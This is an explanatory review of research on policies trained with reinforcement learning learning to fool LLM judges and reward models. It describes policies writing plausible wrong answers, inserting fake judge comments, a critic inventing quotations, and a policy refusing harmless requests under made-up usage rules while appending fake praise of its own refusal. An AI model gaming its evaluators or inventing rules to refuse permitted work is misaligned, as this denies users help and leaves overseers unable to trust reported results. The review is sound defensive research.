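A useful fix has to cover strings that nobody has listed, because there are many more like the ten strings. Zhao and colleagues searched a collection of 1.5 million short texts for phrases with similar embeddings and tried six of these phrases on GPT-4o. The six had average false positive rates of 5% to 26%, depending on the benchmark.

The researchers started from an existing set of 160,000 graded answers and picked 20,000 of its questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote a step-by-step solution to each, and they kept only the first sentence, which usually restated the task. They labelled all 20,000 fragments as wrong, left out anything that matched the ten test strings, and fine-tuned two Qwen models on the combined 180,000 examples. They called the resulting models Master-RMs (master reward models).

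The 7-billion-parameter version accepted 0.1% of the empty answers on average and 2.9% at worst, and the 32-billion-parameter version accepted 0.8% on average and 5.4% at worst. The added rejections did not make the smaller judge noticeably too strict, since its kappa with people was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for Multi-sub RM, the judge trained on only the original 160,000 examples.

That comparison also suggests that ordinary fine-tuning accounted for most of the drop in accepted empty answers. Qwen2.5 7B accepted 12.6% of them before any training as a judge, and Multi-sub RM, built on the same model, accepted 1.1%. The 20,000 fragments account for the further drop to 0.1%. The 12.6% and 1.1% figures come from different prompts, so the split is only approximate.

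*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) later found that at least one string from a much wider pool fooled a Master-RM on about 2% to 10% of questions, but the strings never worked when added to a wrong solution. The original tests also used a fixed list, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new text.

Zhao and colleagues left open what happens with phrases from the end of a solution, such as those that signal reflection or a final check. Every judge they tested had a reference answer, so their results don't show whether the fix would protect a judge without one. The added examples all stop before the solution begins, so they don't train a judge to find the mistake in a complete derivation with a wrong result.

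## What happens when a model is trained against a fixed judge

A policy trained against a reference-free judge typically exploits it by writing complete solutions with wrong results. Without a reference answer, the judge relies largely on how plausible a solution looks, so some wrong solutions pass. Training makes such solutions more common, and a fixed judge, which doesn't change during training, keeps accepting them.

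Suppose a policy answers 100 difficult questions and gets 20 right. The judge accepts all 20 correct answers and 52 of the 80 wrong ones. Then 52 of the 72 rewarded answers are wrong, and they earn the same reward as the correct ones. The policy can raise its reward by solving more problems or by making its wrong answers more convincing, and the second is easier when the problems are too hard for it to solve.

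### Rising approval and flat accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, started from almost exactly these proportions. The study trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. In each round, a model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them itself without a reference answer. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to the ones it had rejected. Separately, a program checked the model's final answers to 1,319 test questions against an answer key not used in training.

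For the 4-billion-parameter model, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The policy and the judge were the same model, so the rise might have come from the judge becoming more lenient. To check, Zhou had the original, untrained model judge the new answers to 128 of the questions. Its false positive rate rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion-parameter model, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted were shorter on average than before training, so padding can't explain the change.

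Zhou also repeated the training with rewards for matching the answer key. Accuracy rose by about three points, and the gap between the pass rate and accuracy barely changed. This suggests that the judge's rewards caused the inflation, since the training method was the same in both cases.

The effect doesn't appear in every run. With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and stayed roughly level in two others. Accuracy barely changed in any of the five.

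### Why accuracy limits the gap

Let a be the policy's accuracy, F the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and M the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge passes the correct answers it doesn't reject and the wrong answers it accepts:

pass rate = a(1 − M) + (1 − a)F

Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap between what the judge reports and the truth:

gap = (1 − a)F − aM

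F is at most 1 and M is at least 0, so the gap is at most 1 − a. A policy that is right 20% of the time can therefore inflate the judge's verdict by at most 80 percentage points, and one that is right 90% of the time by at most 10.

The bound is simple arithmetic, because no judge can pass more than 100% of answers. What Zhou found is how close training comes to it:

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
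|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, arithmetic, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| 8B model, arithmetic, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| 4B model, arithmetic, reasoning allowed | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| 4B model, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The first two rows come from an artificial setting. Zhou switched off the models' usual thinking and had them return only a final answer and a short working, which kept accuracy low on questions that they can normally solve. Policies also have low accuracy on hard tasks without these restrictions. When a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote code with its reasoning switched on, about 30% of its programs passed the tests, and its own verdicts overstated the pass rate by 28 points before any training.

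Zhou forecasts the gap from the policy's accuracy before training, which assumes that training won't lower that accuracy. In one of the experiments below, however, accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.02 while the judge came to accept almost every answer. The final gap was about 0.98, compared with the 0.67 that this method would have forecast.

### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Zhou's main experiment can't show how much the choice of judge matters, because each model judged itself. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) separated the two roles, training two Qwen2.5 policies (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) on GSM8K against eight frozen judges (0.6 to 8 billion parameters), in 12 combinations. Each judge saw the problem and the policy's solution but no reference answer. The GRPO reward was the judge's confidence that the final answer was correct.

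Judge acceptance rose in all 11 combinations for which Wang recorded it. No combination's accuracy on 200 held-out problems, averaged over its runs, rose by more than 0.04, and several combinations became much less accurate.

The accepted mistakes were ordinary. In one problem, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out the three numbers correctly but added them to get 31 instead of 41, and a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer. In a sample of 220 wrong answers that were accepted, the most common first error was a wrong plan for solving the problem (127 answers), followed by an arithmetic error (54).

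Wang measured each judge's ability to discriminate before training as the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, a statistic known as AUC. Guessing would give 0.5. The depth of the exploitation is the rise in the false positive rate as a share of the largest rise possible. If the rate goes from 16% to 47%, it has risen by 31 points out of a possible 84, which is a depth of about 0.37. These are the results for the smaller policy:

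| Judge | AUC before training | Answers accepted | Accuracy | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 59% → 94% | 0.33 → 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 60% → 91% | 0.33 → 0.11 | 0.83 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 0.33 → 0.02 | 0.99 |
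| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 68% → 100% | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.98 |

Policies less deeply fooled the judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Across all 12 combinations of judge and policy, the rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. The 95% interval is −0.94 to −0.14, but the real uncertainty is larger because the combinations share judges and policies. Even the best judge ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers.

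Another possible explanation is that the judge's lead over the policy matters more than the judge's own ability. In one of two comparisons Wang planned to test this, a 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over a 0.5-billion-parameter policy than a 7-billion-parameter judge had over a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy still fooled its judge 3.5 times sooner, which counts against the explanation, but 12 combinations are too few to separate the two effects statistically.

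### What the true-reward control shows

Flat accuracy is evidence against a judge only if the policy could have learned from better rewards. Wang therefore repeated the training with rewards from the answer key. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges' rewards were probably the reason it hadn't improved before. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 5.9, so it may not have been able to learn much in 150 steps with any reward.

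The control also showed that rising accuracy on training samples can give the false impression that a policy is getting better at arithmetic. The accuracy of answers sampled during training rose in 11 of the 12 combinations, and in one it doubled, from 0.23 to 0.47. But when Wang had the policies always pick their most probable next token, accuracy hardly changed in the four improving combinations that the study checked. Training had mostly made the policies more consistent, so their random samples came closer to the answers they already favoured. The same thing happened early in training with true rewards.

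These results come from small models on one easy benchmark, with judges that replied in a single word and no KL penalty. Larger policies can learn from imperfect judges, though they also exploit them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini checked medical answers against rubrics during training, and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the gold standard. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters reached higher panel scores than a smaller one, but the share of newly credited rubric items that the panel rejected grew at a similar rate for all three. The harm was modest, since the version with the highest training reward had a panel score only 0.45% to 1.81% below that of the version the panel scored highest.

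### Larger judges and more accurate ones

In each model family Wang tested, policies fooled the larger judge to a lesser degree. But Zhao and colleagues found that the largest Qwen2.5 judges accepted more empty answers than mid-sized ones did.

The two results don't contradict each other. Wang's largest judge has 8 billion parameters, fewer than the judges in which Zhao and colleagues saw the increase. Zhao and colleagues' judges also had a reference answer, and the largest may have approved their own solutions instead of the policy's. A judge that did this would be bad at detecting an empty answer but might do well on a complete one with a mistake in it. Zhou's results fit Wang's better. After training, larger judges accepted fewer of the policy's wrong answers, but the rates were still high: 91% for the 4-billion-parameter judge, 83% for an 8-billion-parameter one and 77% for a 14-billion-parameter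 one.

A judge's model family matters as well as its size. Among Wang's judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, depth ranged from 0.37 for Qwen to 0.85 for OLMo. A much larger commercial judge can also fail badly. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes an accident in which GPT-4o provided the rewards for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy. At around step 400, the policy's accuracy on a separate set of factual questions, as graded by GPT-4o, jumped from about 5% to 95%. Only 6.7% of the answers GPT-4o marked correct contained the reference answer. The policy had found a formatting style that GPT-4o accepted, with headings, bullet points and bold text. The other models and reward mixtures in the same project looked normal, so a developer could easily have tried several of them and concluded that the judge was safe.

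Policies can also learn to exploit a judge that is highly accurate on a fixed test. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) trained a policy against a small judge fine-tuned to check mathematical answers. The judge had done well on ordinary test answers, but after about 450 training iterations it began giving higher rewards than GPT-4o's verdicts supported, and training later collapsed. Lyu and colleagues compared this judge with the model it was built from. The fine-tuned version was more accurate, at 97.9% against 93.3%, yet policies learned to exploit it in all three runs on hard problems, and the original in only one.

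Lyu and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call exposure, which is how often the policy writes a certain kind of empty answer multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. Developers can measure both rates before training. If a policy writes one kind of empty answer 2% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, about 1.2% of the policy's answers are empty answers of that kind that earn a reward. If the policy writes a second kind 1% of the time and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, the figure is 0.9%. The first kind should become common sooner, even though the judge rejects it more often.

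In 12 of the 36 main runs by Lyu and colleagues, the policy learned to exploit a pattern. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false positive rate in only six. The forecast covers only this first exploit, and in several runs a different pattern that the judge accepted more often later took over. The policy almost never wrote the patterns by itself, so Lyu and colleagues had to plant them in its earlier training. Three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. All the judges had a reference answer, so the policies could not easily earn reward for plausible but wrong solutions.

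All the exploitation happened on hard problems, as Zhou's bound would lead us to expect, and GRPO provides a further reason. In the version of GRPO that Lyu and colleagues used, if only one answer in a group of eight earns a reward, its advantage is about 2.5. If six answers earn a reward, each has an advantage of only about 0.5. On a hard problem, an accepted empty answer is often the only rewarded answer in its group, so training pushes the model strongly towards it.

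Some errors do no harm in training. GRPO, for example, cancels an error that raises every score in a group equally. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained policies against several kinds of flawed checker. A checker that rewarded sufficient citations led the policy to pad its answers with more of them. Checkers whose errors left the answers in the right order, including an LLM judge, did no harm. This may be why policies fooled Wang's better-discriminating judges less. For training, a judge has to rank the policy's own correct answers above its wrong ones, and we can't tell whether it can from its size or its accuracy on other models' answers.

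### Panels of judges

An obvious defence is to use several judges from different companies and reward an answer only if all of them accept it. Zhou tested such a panel, made up of a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge. In Zhou's most fully reported run, the panel accepted 44% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards, although the policy's only judge during training was itself. Across three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training.

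After training, the panel's strictest member, the Llama judge, accepted 57% of the wrong answers on its own, and adding the other two judges lowered this by only about two percentage points. If the three had made independent mistakes, all three would have accepted the same wrong answer about 47% of the time. Zhou attributes this to all three judges responding to the plausibility of the answer. Making an answer more plausible makes it more acceptable to each judge, so no voting rule that counts more approvals in an answer's favour can separate plausible mistakes from correct answers.

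Using the panel to provide the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. A fourth judge, not used in training, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. In learning to satisfy all three judges together, the policy seems to have learned to make mistakes that convince judges in general.

Wang's results are more favorable to panels. Wrong answers that had fooled a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge rarely fooled a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge, but some of those that had fooled larger Qwen judges also fooled the Llama judge. A policy trained against a weak judge may learn mistakes that only that judge misses, and a second judge would catch them. To fool a stronger judge, the policy needs more convincing mistakes, which are more likely to fool other judges too. A panel may also be more useful for detecting this problem than for training.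 If the training judge's approval rate rises much faster than that of a judge outside the training loop, a developer has good reason to pause training and investigate.

### Labels made once and labels renewed

Continuous judging is riskier than one-off labelling, because it can also reward behaviour that becomes common only after training has begun.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows a policy gaming its reward model in online DPO. At every step of online DPO, the policy writes several answers, a judge or reward model labels pairs of them, and DPO updates the policy. In one run, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy was trained to be harmless, using the Beaver reward model. Oh and colleagues checked 16 of its answers at several points in training. None was empty at the start, one was at step 100, ten were at step 200, and all 16 were from step 500 onward. By then the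 reward model scored the policy's answers above those of its starting version more than 70% of the time. A dataset labelled once, before training, would have contained few or no empty answers for the reward model to label as better.

More generally, win rates sometimes rose while the policy lost ability. Oh and colleagues measured general ability by average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. These are some of their results for harmlessness, with randomly chosen pairs:

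| Source of the labels | Policy | Win rate over the starting model | Change in benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (small reward model) | Qwen3 1.7B | 97.9% | −5.3 points |
| DeBERTa | Gemma 2B | 78.9% | −12.4 points |
| Skywork (stronger reward model) | Qwen3 1.7B | 60.9% | +1.2 points |
| GPT-5-mini (LLM judge) | Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1% | +0.5 points |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma 2B | 68.5% | +0.3 points |

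All the large losses came from training against reward models. Some of the averages combine very different results. For the Gemma policy trained against DeBERTa, the standard deviation between runs was 14 points, so a few runs collapsed and others were fine. The stronger Skywork reward model caused no large losses here, but on a set of general instructions, policies trained against it lost about ten points on average, and the runs again varied widely. With judges from the GPT-5 family, benchmark accuracy stayed within about half a point of its starting value.

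The study therefore doesn't show that renewed labels from a good LLM judge destroy general ability, but it doesn't show that training on them is harmless either. The benchmarks consist of short questions with fixed answers, and a policy could keep its score on them while learning to write long replies that the judge rates higher but that are no better.

Oh and colleagues didn't train a policy on one-off labels for comparison, but Zhou's results suggest that such labels aren't entirely safe. In a five-round version of Zhou's experiment, the pass rate climbed to around 0.9 and then levelled off. Much of the rise seems to have come from the first round, when the model had labelled only answers it gave before training. Plausible mistakes were already common in those answers, so one batch of labels was enough to spread them. Renewing the labels is more dangerous for behaviour that starts out rare,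 such as the empty answers above.

### Training a model to write jokes

Researchers can catch a judge's mistakes in arithmetic by checking an answer key, but many of the tasks that need an LLM judge have no key. *Generating the Funniest Joke with RL According to GPT-4.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an informal experiment with one such task. Qwen3-8B wrote jokes, GPT-4.1 scored them, and GRPO trained Qwen on the scores.

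When GPT-4.1 rated how funny each joke was from 1 to 5, Qwen kept repeating well-known jokes. The experimenters then wrote a longer rubric that also rewarded originality. The scores rose, but Qwen's jokes became absurd, and it began adding "bonus jokes" at the end, which GPT-4.1 rewarded. In a second experiment, GPT-4.1 rated only how funny the jokes were, taking originality into account. The scores rose again, and the best jokes got 9 out of 10, but the experimenters didn't find the results funny. GPT-4.1 tended to give high scores to jokes about people swindled by the devil.

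This compares one team's taste with a model's, without a control or a panel of readers, so it is weak evidence of how much the jokes got worse. It does show that a developer without an answer key might notice the problem by reading the output. Changing the judge's instructions gave mixed results. One reader asked Claude about the winning joke, and Claude scored it 6 out of 10. When the reader explained that some of the jokes would be bad and asked for complete honesty, the score fell to 3, with sensible criticism. Another reader tried something similar and still got a 7.

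### A judge that solves the problem first

Zhou's remedy is to make the judge produce its own answer before the policy's answer can influence it. Zhou calls this "de-anchoring", and tested several ways of using the same 4-billion-parameter judge on the policy's wrong answers after training:

| What the judge does | Sees the policy's answer? | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rates the answer | Yes | 90.6% |
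| Is told to recompute the result, then rates the answer | Yes | 71.9% |
| Writes down its own answer, then compares | Yes | 1.2% |
| Solves the problem alone | No | 1.0% |

The second and third rows come from a subset of 128 questions. Telling the judge to recompute didn't help much, probably because it could still follow the policy's working. Zheng and colleagues saw the same thing in 2023, when GPT-4 copied mistakes from the answers it was grading. When the judge had to commit to an answer in writing, it accepted almost no errors, even though it could see the policy's answer.

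Zhou used only the strictest version, in the last row, as the training reward. The judge sees only the question and solves it, and the policy earns a reward only if its final answer exactly matches the judge's. Over three runs, none of about 380 wrong answers earned this reward, which puts the true rate of rewarded wrong answers below about 1%. With the ordinary judge as the reward, that rate rose from 65% to 89% on the same questions.

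A judge that never reads the policy's answer can't be swayed by it. It accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false positive rate can't exceed its own error rate. This judge solved 93% of the problems, which limits false positives to 7%. The actual rate should be lower because two solvers rarely make exactly the same mistake, but it could be closer to 7% if the policy and the judge shared many misconceptions.

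In effect, the judge writes an answer key that is 93% correct, and the reward compares the policy's answers with that key. This works only if the judge can solve the problems. On programming tasks where an 8-billion-parameter judge picked the best of 16 programs, making the judge commit to its own solution reduced the inflation from 38 points to 23. It slightly increased the inflation for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can match, so it doesn't suit questions such as why ice floats, where two correct explanations may share hardly any words.

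Part of the improvement may come from the judge's extra reasoning. In the Gemma policy experiment, the judge that solved problems alone had reasoning switched on and could write 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge could write only 256. Zhou showed that the new reward prevents this kind of gaming, but not that a policy learns more from it, since the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

### A second model that criticises the answer

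A judge that can't solve the problems might still recognise a mistake when somebody points it out. This is the idea behind debate training, which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested at Google DeepMind. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, much more capable than Wang's or Zhou's. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the competition-style mathematics problems by itself. Training with a critic works as follows:

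1. The policy writes a solution.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, acts as a critic and argues that the solution is wrong.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times, and r is the share of verdicts in the solution's favour.
4. The solution earns a reward of r and the criticism earns 1 − r, and both rewards train the shared model.

Developers need the critic only during training. Afterwards they keep the model's first answer and drop the rest.

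Without a critic, accuracy rose at first, unlike in most of Wang's runs, and then fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. The policy learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed, and insert comments that appeared to come from the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

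With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as they had been at the start for much longer. These are the highest accuracies that each method reached on held-out problems:

| Training reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered 2.1 points (about 45%) of the 4.7-point gap between the judge and the true reward. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. On tasks without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy is about to fall, so they can't stop training in time.

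The critic was most useful when the judge was weak. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, and the policy then gamed it faster. Adding a critic slowed this down, and letting the policy answer the criticism slowed it further. With both, the weakened judge nearly matched the normal one. Two simpler changes did worse than the judge alone. Having the judge compare two solutions led the policy to game it faster, and requiring the policy to number its steps made accuracy peak lower and then fall quickly.

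The critic also learned to game the judge. It often pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems and wrote in bold and capital letters. It made up quotations when it faced the weakened judge. Telling the critic to admit when a solution was correct made no difference in the end, because admitting it earned no reward. In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic's proper role to that of a defence lawyer, who argues one side whether or not it is right. They consider it acceptable for a critic to lie, as long as the solutions improve.

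In early experiments without a length limit, the critic's arguments grew longer until it won almost every time, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues therefore penalised visible criticism above a limit of 50 to 150 words, but did not limit the critic's private reasoning. They accept that a short criticism may be unable to explain a subtle mistake. It is also unclear how much better a critic could get at helping the judge. When they used the answer key to reward a critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, the critic learned only slowly, even though the same model could learn to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

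Debate training also takes more compute. Only half of each batch trains the policy to solve problems, and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. Using a frozen critic would take less compute, but in early tests this did no better than using the judge alone.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a model trained strongly enough against any fixed source of rewards, however intelligent, will find flaws in it unless something in the training process prevents this. Every policy they trained directly against a judge learned to exploit it. Their evidence comes from mathematics, where a critic can point to a definite error. They expect judges to find it much harder to tell sound criticism from merely persuasive criticism on questions of taste or value, which have no answer key.

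## Whether judges that reason are harder to game

A reasoning judge can work through a problem before grading the answer, and on fixed tests it catches more of the plausible mistakes that policies learn to write than a judge that replies in one word. The results from training are less reassuring. In the most thorough experiment so far, policies trained against reasoning judges kept scoring higher by the gold standard, but when the researchers read one policy's answers, they found that it was refusing harmless requests and inventing rules to justify the refusals.

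### How developers train a judge to reason

Telling a model to think before it judges doesn't always make it more accurate. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) found that this instruction lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for judges and reward models, from 68.8% to 58.8%, and made almost no difference to Qwen2.5 7B. Developers therefore train the judge to reason, usually with reinforcement learning on pairs of answers where they already know which is better. The judge writes its reasoning and a verdict, and receives a reward if the verdict is right. Nobody has to write examples of good reasoning, because training reinforces whatever reasoning led to correct verdicts.

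Developers can also produce the pairs without human labels. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 22,000 synthetic pairs. For 17,000 chat prompts, a language model altered the prompt and answered the altered version, and that answer became the worse one in the pair. The altered ice question might ask why ice melts in water, and even a good answer to that would be a bad answer to the original. The other 5,000 prompts were mathematics problems, where the worse answer had the wrong result.

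The order of the answers may still sway a judge trained this way. When Whitehouse and colleagues rewarded an 8-billion-parameter judge only for being right in both orders, the share of verdicts that changed with the order fell from 36.8% to 28.7% on a set of pairs with checkable answers. They also trained a judge to score each answer separately, rewarding it when the better answer got the higher score. Order can't affect this judge, but the judge gave both answers the same score in 9.4% of the pairs.

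Some training methods give the judge more help. Huang and colleagues first trained their judges to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on 707 difficult pairs, and then used reinforcement learning. TIR-Judge, the method in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), trains judges to write and run code while they judge, so they can compute a result instead of guessing.

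### The case for reasoning judges

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) offers a clean comparison, because it trained judges with and without reasoning from the same starting models and on the same data. These are their accuracies on RewardBench:

| Category | 7B, no reasoning | 7B, reasoning | 32B, no reasoning | 32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.0% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 94.7% |
| Difficult chat | 69.7% | 70.4% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
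| Safety | 85.5% | 80.7% | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| Reasoning problems | 79.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Overall | 80.2% | 82.2% | 90.4% | 91.2% |

Nearly all the gain from reasoning comes from problems the judge has to work out. On difficult chat, the larger judge scored four points lower with reasoning than without it. This matters because developers mostly need LLM judges for open-ended requests.

Other comparisons favour reasoning more clearly. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters and found them about ten points more accurate with reasoning, for less than twice the compute. Adding worked examples to the prompt instead took more than eight times the compute and helped only modestly. The reasoning judges were also about 6% more consistent when the researchers introduced biases, such as a changed order or a claim that most people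 prefer one answer. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini less susceptible to bias, though length and order still affected LLM judges. *J4R* (2025) reports that judges trained with reinforcement learning still guess on hard pairs and change their verdicts when the answers swap places.

There is also an argument that reasoning should make a judge harder to game, since a conventional reward model doesn't have to point to any evidence for its score. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight such models on pairs of answers, one good and one altered to exploit the model. On average, they preferred the good answer 68% to 84% of the time, but every model was weak against some exploits. One model preferred the good answer in only 21% of pairs where the alteration removed expressions of uncertainty. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse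 than several smaller ones on most types of exploit.

*RationalRewards* (2026), a study of image generation, argues that a reward is harder to inflate when the judge must first justify a score on each criterion. In its experiments, training on scores alone raised the reward while the images got visibly worse. When the judge also wrote reasons, reward and quality rose together. The argument assumes that the reasons determine the score, but a judge could pick a score first and then find reasons for it.

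Reasoning judges have worked in training too. *Reward Reasoning Model* used its 32-billion-parameter judge, RRM-32B, to train a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. The judge compared each of eight answers with four of the others, and the researchers turned the wins and losses into Elo ratings, as in chess. The policy's accuracy rose steadily on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two question sets with answer keys. This is good evidence, because persuasive writing can't raise a score based on an answer key.

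The same judge also labelled about 80,000 pairs for DPO. Training on these labels raised the policy's Arena-Hard score from 18.3 to 55.4, compared with 51.9 when GPT-4o supplied the labels. The margins of error overlap, and an LLM judge grades Arena-Hard, so this result is weaker evidence.

### A controlled test by Meta and Yale

Liu and colleagues, from Meta and Yale, compared judges that reason with judges that don't by using both in training. As in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiment, a larger model served as the gold standard. This model, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores, trained policies against those judges, and then had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

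The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to predict the score directly. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first imitated the gold judge's written reasoning and scores. They then went through reinforcement learning with this reward, where s is the gold judge's score and ŝ is the smaller judge's:

reward = −1 if ŝ is not a whole number from 0 to 9

reward = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81 otherwise

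The 81 is the square of the largest possible error, nine points. If the gold judge gives an answer 8, a judge earns 0.99 for giving it 7, 0.89 for 5 and 0.56 for 2. A malformed reply lowers the reward far more than a near miss does. This fits Liu and colleagues' observation that this stage mainly taught the judges to produce valid replies. The share of malformed replies fell from between 5% and 10% to less than 1%.

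Liu and colleagues trained three policies: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. Against non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually got the highest possible score, 9, from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores rose and then fell. With larger judges, the gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but they fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. None of the four KL penalty strengths tried with that judge and the Llama policy stopped the reward hacking.

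Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also came close to the highest score from their own judges, but this time the gold scores kept rising. They rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Gold scores eventually declined for policies trained against the smallest reasoning judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters. For the two larger judges, the curves alone would have suggested that reasoning had solved the problem.

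### What the policy had learned

Liu and colleagues then read the answers of a Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. By step 1,100, it was refusing ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits, and citing a usage policy rule it had made up to forbid the request. It also added text that made the answer appear to have ended, followed by an assessment praising the refusal as correct. The researchers found this strategy throughout the 100 or so answers they inspected.

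This is gaming through false claims that the judge accepts in its reasoning. In the example that Liu and colleagues print in full, the gold judge treats the invented rule as real, concludes that a refusal was the right response and gives a score of 9. The sharp rise in the gold score therefore can't count as an improvement, because the gold judge was fooled too.

In early trials, Liu and colleagues had seen answers written to win a high score, so the judges' instructions already warned about them. They then changed the format and content of the gold judge's prompt and added rules aimed at this particular strategy, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

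The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the second version of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The table gives win rates statistically adjusted for style. One of the two Llama policies was trained with a judge that scored single answers, and the other with an 8-billion-parameter judge that compared pairs.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
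|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, single-answer reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

A policy that refused to write ranked third on creative writing, above DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. It did much worse on the hard prompts, which include programming and mathematics. The two Qwen policies didn't match these results on this benchmark, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models.

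The pairwise policy did well on both sets, winning 99.2% of comparisons on creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts without the adjustment for style. It used a somewhat different strategy, adding requirements to the user's request that its own answer met and the other answer probably didn't. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own requirements and marked the other answer down. For the hard prompts, the benchmark's instructions tell GPT-4.1 to write its own answer before judging, much like Zhou's remedy for arithmetic. This step gives little protection if the judge has misunderstood the user's request.

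### What made the difference

Liu and colleagues varied the judge to find out why some policies fooled only their own judge while others also fooled the gold standard. Agreement in this table is Krippendorff's alpha (which corrects for chance) multiplied by 100, computed on 738 ordinary answers.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Reward hacking |
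| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning from reinforcement learning only | 85.10 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning from reinforcement learning only | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, imitated reasoning, 43 tokens | 79.88 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, imitated reasoning, 200 tokens | 85.99 | Higher gold scores, but below those with 982 tokens |
| 4B, imitated reasoning, full length | 85.94 | Gold score kept rising |
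| 8B, imitated reasoning, 982 tokens | 89.34 | Gold score kept rising |

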